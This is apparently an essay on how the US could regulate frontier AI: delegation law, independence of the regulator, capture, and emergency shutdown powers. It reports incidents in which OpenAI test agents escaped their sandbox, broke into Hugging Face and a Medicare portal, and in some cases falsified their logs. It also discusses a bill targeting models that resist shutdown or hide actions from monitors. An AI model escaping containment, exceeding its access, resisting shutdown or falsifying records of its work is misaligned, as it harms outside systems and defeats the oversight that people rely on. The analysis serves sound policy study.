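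The court applied this test again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The FCC sets the rate every quarter, using figures from a private company. The challengers argued that Congress had in effect handed over the power to tax without setting a maximum. The court upheld the scheme by six votes to three because Congress had made clear both the policy and its limits, including that the money should be "sufficient" for the purpose. It accepted the private company's role because the FCC still made the final decision. An AI regulator that revised a test every quarter with help from private experts could rely on this ruling.

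Congress does not have to choose the acceptable level of risk itself. In a 2001 case about the Clean Air Act, the Supreme Court said that a statute does not have to specify how much of a harm is too much. So a law telling a regulator to prevent "unreasonable" risks from frontier models would probably be constitutional, but the regulator would then set the acceptable level of risk without a public vote.

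Delegation is less secure when an agency uses its power for something Congress did not plainly have in mind, because the major questions doctrine, applied in *West Virginia v. EPA*, requires clear authorization. A statute that named frontier models and explicitly let the regulator block them would largely meet this requirement. But if the regulator used a law about catastrophic accidents to slow job losses, a court would very likely stop it, even if the policy were popular.

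Under *Loper Bright*, judges would also decide what "severe risk" meant if Congress forbade it without defining it. But the ruling lets Congress expressly give that decision to the agency, for example by writing "as the secretary determines". Judges would then check that the secretary stayed within the statute and gave good reasons. They still tend to defer to agencies on technical findings, and in a 1983 case about nuclear waste the Supreme Court said they should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

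Congress might prefer to delegate freely and keep a quick way to overrule officials' decisions. From the 1930s it often did so with the legislative veto, which let one or both chambers cancel a decision without the president's approval. The House of Representatives used this power to order the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, a former student whose visa had expired, after an immigration judge had allowed him to stay. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and sending it to the president. According to the dissent, nearly 200 statutes contained similar vetoes.

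The Congressional Review Act of 1996 is the nearest legal substitute. For a limited period after an agency issues a rule, a simple majority of each chamber can vote to cancel it, and senators can't filibuster. The president can veto the cancellation, so Congress mostly uses the act just after a new president takes office, against rules from the previous administration. Congress could cancel the 5% threshold, but not the order against a single model, because the act does not cover rules about particular companies. Cancelling the threshold could also do lasting damage, because the regulator would then need a new law to issue one that was "substantially the same".

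### Who can dismiss the regulator

All three frontier AI bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. Congress has often given regulators more distance from politics by using commissions, whose members the president could remove only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court largely closed off that option on June 29, 2026.

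In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the president could dismiss Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent on which dozens of agencies had relied. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress can probably no longer protect commissioners from such dismissal if they issue binding rules, decide cases or sue on the government's behalf. A regulator that set thresholds and blocked models would do at least some of this. On the same day, the court let members of the Federal Reserve's board keep their protection because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

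The ruling has a democratic argument in its favor. The US Supreme Court relied on James Madison, who told Congress in 1789 that a "chain of dependence" should run from the lowest officials up to the president, and from the president to the community. If a commissioner nobody can dismiss sets a bad threshold, voters have no one to punish. A removable regulator can also change course quickly after an election.

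But the chain gives voters little control over this kind of decision. People vote for a president on many issues at once, and few will base their vote on a biology test. A president in a second term can't run again. *A President Unbound*, an article in the *California Law Review*, predicts that the ruling will increase unchecked presidential power. For AI, the danger is that a president could dismiss a regulator for blocking a supporter's model or refusing to block a critic's.

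Congress can still use procedural rules to make interference harder. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners before an agency can act, or a supermajority that includes a member of the minority party. It warns that either rule could slow an agency or stop it from acting. The Federal Election Commission needs four members to make most important decisions, and when it fell below that number in spring 2025, it could not penalize anyone for months.

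An AI commission could limit this problem by letting its chair alone impose a 30-day block, while requiring support from both parties to extend the block or relax the threshold. That would keep the first response fast. But a president could still discourage the chair from acting, so someone outside the commission would also need the right to make it review a dangerous model.

### Capture, secrecy and a small staff

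Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. It can happen without bribery, since officials may depend on companies for information or hope to work for them later. After the 737 MAX crashes, House investigators obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who checked designs on the Federal Aviation Administration's behalf. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure in that work.

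The danger is greater when rules change often. In the annotated copy of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan points out that an agency free to update its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the subject best. Notice and comment helps because companies must make their case where critics can answer it. Khan would also have the regulator publish its testing methods, get independent researchers to validate them, and keep the final wording in public hands. Good testers will often have worked at the companies they test, so they would need rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before going back. These safeguards would slow the regulator somewhat, but much less than passing a new statute would.

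An agency free of company control might still leave the public out. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability* (2024), uses the sociologist Ulrich Beck's term "subpolitics" for decisions that experts and interest groups settle among themselves. They may debate how to make a system fair or safe without ever asking whether anyone should use it for a particular purpose. This is a reasonable criticism of the 5% test, which gives commenters no way to object to replacing teachers with AI. But it is mainly a reason for Congress to decide such questions itself, because a regulator that decided them without clear authority would soon be sued. Bogiatzis-Gibbons also wants an authority independent of the executive to supervise the government's own use of AI. After *Slaughter*, such a body could probably investigate and report to Congress, as the GAO does, but not issue binding orders.

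Secrecy makes capture harder to detect. Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help attackers do the same. But the government now withholds more than that reason justifies. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But CAISI's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, so the halt may not have covered foreign models. A regulator could publish its threshold, the result and its reasons, and show the dangerous details only to judges and congressional committees.

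CAISI, the most likely core of a future regulator, is weak on both funding and independence. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year consists of $10 million from Congress and $5 million, half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, which the Institute for Progress (IFP) considers enough for only a limited version of the center. IFP's $84 million estimate covers research, testing and advice, but not the lawyers and inspectors that a regulator with the power to block would need, so the full cost would be higher.

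The government does not appear to publish the size of CAISI's staff. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has roughly 100 employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Transformer reported that this was more than three times CAISI's number, which suggests that CAISI has about 30 people at most. At IFP's figure of $350,000 for each technical employee, including overheads, $10 million would pay for about 29 people and nothing else. The team is capable, and until at least July it included Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. But if five developers each released a model every three months, the team would have to examine 20 models a year.

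The center's independence has also shrunk. In April the White House removed the center's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor resigned within months, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center still had no permanent head. CAISI apparently tested Fable 5 days before the Commerce Department acted against the model in June, but Transformer found that CAISI's work had little influence on the outcome, which depended more on presidential advisers and business leaders.

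In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Supporters think the move could bring the center more attention and money. Kratsios told a House hearing in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry. Both sides could be right. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* offers little reassurance about the center's independence. It calls the center industry's main point of contact in government and includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments among its duties.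 The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role, promoting and regulating nuclear power, before Congress abolished it.

### Speed with conditions attached

Congress has several ways to let a regulator move quickly and still limit what it can do.

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the Food and Drug Administration hire more reviewers, and the agency has accepted targets for how quickly it decides. The program expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it each time, probably because both the agency and the companies would lose if it lapsed. The GAO found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. But in 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems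 later, though the agency disputed their data. An AI regulator could use the same design, but the fees would make it depend partly on the companies it regulated. And if a safety rule had a sunset clause, developers who disliked the rule could try to end it by blocking renewal.

Automatic triggers set in advance what happens if a regulator misses a deadline. A 1984 law banned companies from burying untreated hazardous waste after certain dates unless the EPA had set treatment standards. The ban gave waste companies a strong reason to want the standards finished. The agency had missed many earlier deadlines, but it completed the last main set of standards in May 1990, just as the final date arrived. Under OpenAI's blueprint, by contrast, a missed deadline lets the developer release its model. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead, which seems a sensible compromise while CAISI is so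 small.

A trigger could also pause a release automatically when a model failed a specified test. This has a strong democratic basis, because legislators would have voted on the consequence beforehand and officials could not quietly spare a favoured company. But someone would still have to run the test, and developers would have a strong incentive to train models to pass it. Congress could not avoid presidential control of the test by assigning it to the GAO. In 1985 it made automatic spending cuts depend on a report by the GAO's head, and the Supreme Court struck down the arrangement because Congress could remove that official.

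An agency can also skip advance notice and comment when it has "good cause", meaning the usual procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The GAO estimated that agencies published about 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first publishing a proposal. They often invited comments afterwards but did not always answer them.

Two rules from November 2021 show how differently courts can treat urgency. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration used an emergency power to require large employers to have workers vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested weekly. An appeals court suspended the rule a day after publication, and the Supreme Court blocked it ten weeks later because Congress had authorized the agency to address dangers at work, not public health in general. The same day, the Supreme Court allowed a vaccination rule for staff at hospitals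 and other facilities that receive federal health funds, and accepted the government's reasons for skipping advance comment. Both rules responded to the same emergency, but the second fitted its statute better. Congress could therefore help an AI regulator by describing the emergencies in which it may use such powers, and could make each emergency rule expire after six months unless the regulator had completed the normal procedure. Orders to shut down a system already causing harm also raise the question of who should be in charge.

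The private verification organizations in the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts draw heavily on *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their plan, government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every developer must hire one of these regulators. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and government checks their results and withdraws the licence of any that fail. Elected officials would still decide how much risk is acceptable, while the regulators could change their methods as fast as the technology changes.

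Measuring outcomes is the weak point. Officials can count car crashes and quickly notice a lax regulator of self-driving cars, but a lax regulator of frontier models might have a perfect record until the first catastrophe. The government would therefore need its own experts to repeat some of the tests. In 2023, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled a market for private regulators and warned against paying them only for the violations they catch, because companies would adjust their behaviour to the level of scrutiny, leaving regulators little to gain from better methods. They recommended paying regulators regularly and withholding the money from any that missed something they should have found.

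The law also limits how much a private body may decide. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the securities industry's self-regulator probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the government could review the decision. That ruling may soon matter for AI. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Jay Clayton, the head of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, may let leading developers set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees that self-regulator. The commission has its own staff and legal powers, but as far as is known, the Force does not.

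### Delegating decisions to AI systems

AI could speed up many of these steps by sorting comments, drafting rules and running far more tests than 30 people can. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, asks how much of the decision itself officials could safely hand over. The paper treats this as a new form of the problem Congress faces when it gives power to agencies that know more than it does and may not share its aims. An AI system could likewise know more than the officials who use it and not share their aims.

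Caputo takes several safeguards from administrative law. Each delegation should have a specific, limited purpose. The system should give the real reasons for its decisions, since courts don't let agencies defend a decision with reasons they thought of later. It should also have to consider public comments. Some choices, perhaps including critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, should stay with people or under close human supervision.

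Caputo gives the example of the threshold at which a developer must run a full set of safety tests. An AI system could study the evidence and propose a level, and an accountable person would accept or reject it. Similarly, the imagined regulator could have an AI system check every month whether 5% still correctly translated Congress's limit of 1 in 100,000, as estimates of the number of attackers changed. The regulator could not change the limit itself. It would also need a legal way to change the 5% figure often, perhaps by using a formula that had already gone through notice and comment.

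American law would require some human control anyway, because the Constitution reserves significant government authority for properly appointed officers. But an official who receives a 2,000-page analysis every month may approve it without understanding it. Requiring reasons is also less useful if the reasons the system states are not what produced its answer. Caputo hopes that tools for examining a model's internal workings could eventually provide a better check than exists for human officials, whose minds nobody can inspect. The paper presents its analysis as preliminary, and a regulator could not yet base a contested order on those tools alone.

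A regulator as small as CAISI also could not build its own frontier model, so it would probably have to use one from a company it regulated, or a weaker one whose weights were public. It could put the same question to several competitors' models and investigate when their answers differed, but models trained on much the same data might make the same mistakes.

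## Who decides the response when an AI system causes harm?

A regulator can usually take days or weeks to decide whether to block a new model. But when an AI system is already inside someone else's computers, a decision that slow may do little good, and the only people able to act may be employees of the company running the system. Those employees may not realize what is happening, as OpenAI found twice in 2026.

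### From OpenAI's tests to Hugging Face

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of the agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got out of their test environment. They passed messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

| Date | Who knew, who learned of it and who acted |
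|---|---|
| May 7 | The events behind the breach begin while OpenAI is testing an unreleased model |
| May | OpenAI engineers see some unauthorized traffic but do not understand its wider significance |
| July 9 | The agents enter Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that autonomous agents have attacked it; OpenAI asks whether the attack affected OpenAI |
| July 19 | OpenAI finds an attack on one of its internal systems and starts cancelling credentials |
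| July 20 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, hears that it already has, and realizes that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI accepts responsibility in public |

Fortune (2026) reported that two OpenAI employees gave the May 7 date at a security conference. The account of the events of July 16 to 20 comes from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

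For the nine weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, only OpenAI could have stopped them. Hugging Face locked the agents out of its own servers but could not end the tests. No federal statute clearly empowered an official to halt a company's internal test, and OpenAI did not know there was anything to report.

OpenAI conceded on August 26 that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It published a 37-page account that day, alongside a 91-page analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only July 7 to 13. That week includes the break-in but not May and June, when a decision to stop would have done the most good.

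The disclosure did have one useful effect, which was to prompt Anthropic to review roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Anthropic found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

### The Medicare portal

On June 19, Australian time, another OpenAI agent, assigned to research medical spending, broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

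OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the message the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness four days after that. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email.

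News of the breach reached the prime minister's office 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it, and the Australian government took nine to tell its own leaders. By then there was probably nothing left to stop, because OpenAI had found no sign that the agent still had access. Officials could repair the portal, but they had no say in whether OpenAI kept running such agents in the meantime. They did not fully control the announcement either, and government staff worried that OpenAI would make it before they were ready.

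Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government's own inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also criticized the government, whose procedures worked well for attacks by malicious hackers but did not suit a new kind of incident with no attacker. It recommended that ministers consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time.

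In November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator (ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026)) and "significant penalties" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). A reporting deadline would shorten only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 72 hours of recording it, Services Australia would have known in mid-August, still almost two months after it happened. Shortening the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach would take better monitoring inside the company.

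### A secret pause on cryptography research

In the third case, government officials knew months before the public did that some of the encryption used on the internet has mathematical flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI had each discovered this while testing unreleased models. Nothing had gone wrong in the tests, but there was a danger that someone else might steal or repeat the work and use it.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast in the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is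 unclear whether all of them did.

On December 2, the NSA, CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) and the White House cyber office told the public that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, but the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to move faster to newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that the companies had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

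Accounts differ on how much choice the companies had. The privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, cites a Reuters report of December 6 and describes a shutdown that the NSA had already imposed, along with rules it had proposed for future research. The companies could have refused a request, at least on paper, but an order would have needed a legal basis, which people outside government can't check if they haven't seen the order. The companies seem to have disagreed somewhat with the NSA, since they argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

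There is a good case for keeping the details secret, because naming the weak standard would show attackers where to look. But Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes how the lack of information also let rumours spread, including that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and to have NIST speak for it instead of the NSA. That seems sensible, since the NSA also collects intelligence by breaking other people's encryption and so has an interest in some weaknesses staying unfixed.

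The pause may be part of a wider practice of secret government review. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei describes this as "like a secret regulatory regime" and approves of it as "smart, proactive thinking". It may well have prevented harm, but voters can't judge it or the unpublished August framework.

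### Investigations after the event

Other public bodies became involved only after the harm had occurred. In October, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Its power to act against deceptive promises may make companies more careful about what they say, but it has no obvious way to stop a dangerous test in progress.

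The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month.

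It is unclear how far those powers reach. The agents broke into Hugging Face about three weeks before the powers began. The act also exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and some lawyers think this covers the tests in question, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that a test stopped being exempt once it reached another company's servers. But the exception for real-world testing seems to have been written for planned trials, and a court might not apply it to an accident.

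### The kill switch bill

Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their models. It would also let the secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, order them to do so. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement or a judge's approval.

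Before giving an order, the secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- a model hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
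- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The order must be proportionate to the incident and could range from suspending a few accounts to shutting down the model. A company that disobeyed could pay up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. The bill applies to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such models in the previous year.

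Three of the four findings require no harm, so a model that concealed one action from a monitor could justify an order. But the incident must already have happened, so the secretary could not use this power on the basis of a forecast, however alarming. Anthropic's leaked draft, by contrast, would have let the government go to court over an imminent risk.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The secretary would have to report to Congress on each order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision or the secretary's report, and doesn't specify when an order ends. These are weak controls on an official whom the president can dismiss.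 A hostile administration could keep a critic's model offline for months over a minor act of concealment.

The bill's definitions also fit the events of 2026 badly. A covered incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. OpenAI would have a respectable argument that the attack wasn't covered, though the government could reply that the agents had left the test by then. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that one of the models was also unreleased. The bill covers companies that make the technology available to others, so it might not cover a model that only employees can use. CISA could update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year, but not the definition of an incident.

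An order would have come months too late in Australia's case, and the cryptography findings did not fit any type of incident on the list.

The bill text on Lieu's website has a print date of July 13, three days before Hugging Face's announcement, which probably explains why it doesn't address a model that escapes during a test. Lieu has since cited the hacks as a reason for Congress to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). A short amendment could make the testing exemption end as soon as a model affects someone outside the test. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary similar emergency powers, so Congress would also need to decide which department is in charge.

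### Who is able to say no

A power to order a shutdown is useful only if somebody notices the danger and is willing to act on it. On this problem, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke et al., October 2026) argues that organizations give control away one delegation at a time, rather than AI taking it from people, until nobody is in a position to refuse.

They distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control means that someone can monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. A kill switch provides technical control, but it does little good if the person holding it doesn't know about the problem or would lose their job for using it.

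The paper asks developers, investors, governments and users of AI to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organization can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An acceptable answer needs a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop mechanism that someone has used or tested. Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with publication, because one company can do that alone, and move to contracts and laws later. They looked at fifty older mechanisms, including football referees and bank supervisors, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. This is fairly weak evidence, because the list probably omits rules that one party tried and everyone then forgot.

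The Hugging Face case is a good test of the argument. OpenAI had some technical control. It rebuilt a service that the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built another board within days of the evaluations restarting. OpenAI's institutional control was weaker. Its engineers had a warning in May, but the company did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

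The first question would therefore have helped less than the paper implies. Even if OpenAI had publicly named an employee with authority to stop the tests, that person would have needed a reason to do so, and in May nobody thought the traffic was important. The second question is more useful, because no outsider had the authority to intervene while the agents were active, and the outside reviewers who came later worked within dates that OpenAI chose. An independent team that saw the traffic in May might also have missed its meaning, but it would have had less reason to want the tests to continue.

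The idea behind the third question fits this case very well, though the literal question does not, because the delay had little to do with AI building AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long a new system takes to build and how long an independent team takes to check it, and to say in advance what must be finished before the next step. Under such a rule, the unexplained traffic in May would have been an unresolved issue, and OpenAI would have had to resolve it or record who had decided to accept it before continuing.

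The paper's proposed supervisor could halt certain actions and would be funded by all participating companies through a shared fund. It would be more independent than any evaluator was in July, but that independence would rest on a contract among companies. Voters could not remove the supervisor or change the list of things it may stop, so this could only be a first step.

### Hours to act, years to undo

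In an emergency, the people who can act within hours have a strong claim to do so. Hugging Face cancelled credentials without waiting for an official, and few people would have wanted it to wait. The NSA's defenders can also argue that a public debate about pausing cryptography research would have revealed to foreign governments which research to steal.

Emergency powers can be hard to revoke. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and every president since has renewed it. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as President Trump did in 2019 with the emergency he had declared over the border with Mexico.

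Secrecy makes this worse. An expiry date on a government power is a weak control when most of the people affected don't know what their representatives are renewing. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress gave the government wider access to business records in terrorism investigations and set an expiry date so that members would have to review the power. From 2006 the government secretly used it to let the NSA collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress renewed the power in 2010 and 2011, and the public did not learn how the NSA was using it until Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court held that the law had never authorized the program, and Congress ended it.

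The Commerce Department decided when to lift its controls on Fable 5, which it did after 18 days.

Short-lived orders would help with shutdowns, as they would with blocks on a model's release. American courts already issue them as temporary restraining orders. A judge can grant one without hearing the other side, but it normally lasts no more than 14 days, after which the judge has to hear both sides. If shutdown orders under the Lieu–Moran bill expired on the same terms, the secretary could act as quickly as the bill now allows, and a company facing an arbitrary order would lose two weeks instead of several months.

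Secret requests to stop AI research or hold back a model need a different control. The president must approve each covert operation abroad in writing, within 48 hours in an emergency, and tell the congressional intelligence committees. Congress could require the same for these requests. That would not be enough, because the committees knew about the phone records program and it continued. If the government also had to disclose that each request existed after, say, six months, without the technical details, voters could eventually judge it.

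### Deciding beforehand when to stop

Another way to act quickly is to decide before the emergency, but rules made in advance can easily go wrong. After the crash of October 1987, American stock exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts, triggered by falls of a fixed number of points in the Dow Jones index. Share prices rose so much over the next decade that a fall of about 7% closed the market early in October 1997, and the exchanges switched to percentages the following year. China introduced its own halts in January 2016, with triggers so tight that they closed the market twice in four trading days. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before trading stopped, and regulators suspended the rule that week.

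An AI trigger set at a fixed amount of computing power would go out of date in much the same way. A rule about behaviour should last longer. For example, if an agent contacts an outside system it has no permission to use, the developer might have to stop that run at once, tell a regulator within a day, and suspend related tests until someone independent has explained what happened. OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorized traffic in May, so such a rule could have stopped the tests weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, even though nobody yet understood what the traffic meant.

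False alarms would be a serious problem at this scale. If a detector wrongly flagged one run in a million, a billion runs would produce 1,000 false alarms, and a company that had to halt all its tests each time could struggle to finish them. A first alarm should therefore trigger a narrow, automatic stop, and only repeated or confirmed alarms should trigger a wider halt. The number of alarms needed for each halt depends partly on how much risk is acceptable, so Congress could decide which kinds of event require a halt and leave the exact numbers to a regulator. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rules do not remove discretion but "relocate it into defining, measuring, and verifying the trigger".

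Verification is harder for AI than for shares, because everyone can see a price fall, but the developer may be the only one who can see that an agent has crossed a limit. The developer would also have reasons to call the event minor. The agents' own activity logs can't be relied on, because some agents falsified theirs in July. A separate system would have to keep the record and alert someone outside the company at the same time as its staff.

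## What does the public want, and how can it be heard?

Legislators who decide in advance when an AI company must stop are acting for the public, so it helps to know what the public thinks. Polls show fairly clearly that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and that an even larger majority want companies to meet independent safety standards. Polls are much less helpful on how strict those standards should be, how long a delay is worth having, and who should decide.

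### A majority for slowing down

Two months after the Hugging Face attack became public, Quinnipiac University ran one of the most detailed polls of 2026. It surveyed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). In the university's release, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 91% of respondents thought it very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. Respondents also favoured requiring developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows AI down, by 86% to 9%.

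Only 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had "not so much" and 45% had "none at all". But *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites another September poll, which found that 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. The two views are consistent, since a company's warning about its own product is easier to believe than its promise to handle the danger well.

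In five national polls from 2026, between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. Pollsters have asked about the speed of AI in several ways. Pew Research Center, in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and AP-NORC, in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), used the simplest version of the question, whether AI was moving too fast. Quinnipiac offered people four courses of action. Fox News asked voters to choose between caution and the race with China, according to Balara (2025) in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, asked about a pause.

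| Poll | Who answered | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Adults | AI is advancing too quickly, at about the right pace, too slowly, or not sure | 63%, 19%, 2%, 16% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Adults | AI is developing too fast, about right, or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults | Stop until someone can evaluate safety, slow down, or one of two other options | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
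| Balara, December 2025 | Registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80%, 20% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Adults | Support for an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two thirds |

The first two polls had almost the same share of people worried about speed. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while more of AP-NORC's respondents thought the pace was about right or too slow. Some people without an opinion probably choose a moderate answer if they have to choose. The polls were seven months apart, so events may also explain part of the difference.

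Support for stopping depends much more on the alternatives. Only 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose it, but more than two thirds of likely voters told Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, that they agreed with Sanders and Casar's plan to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to the news site Common Dreams. The firm's politics may have influenced how it put the question. Even a neutral question could produce such a gap, though. Suppose that everyone in Quinnipiac's 30% would accept a pause if it were the only proposal on offer, and so would three quarters of the 47% who preferred to slow down. Support for the pause would then be

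30% + 0.75 × 47% ≈ 65%

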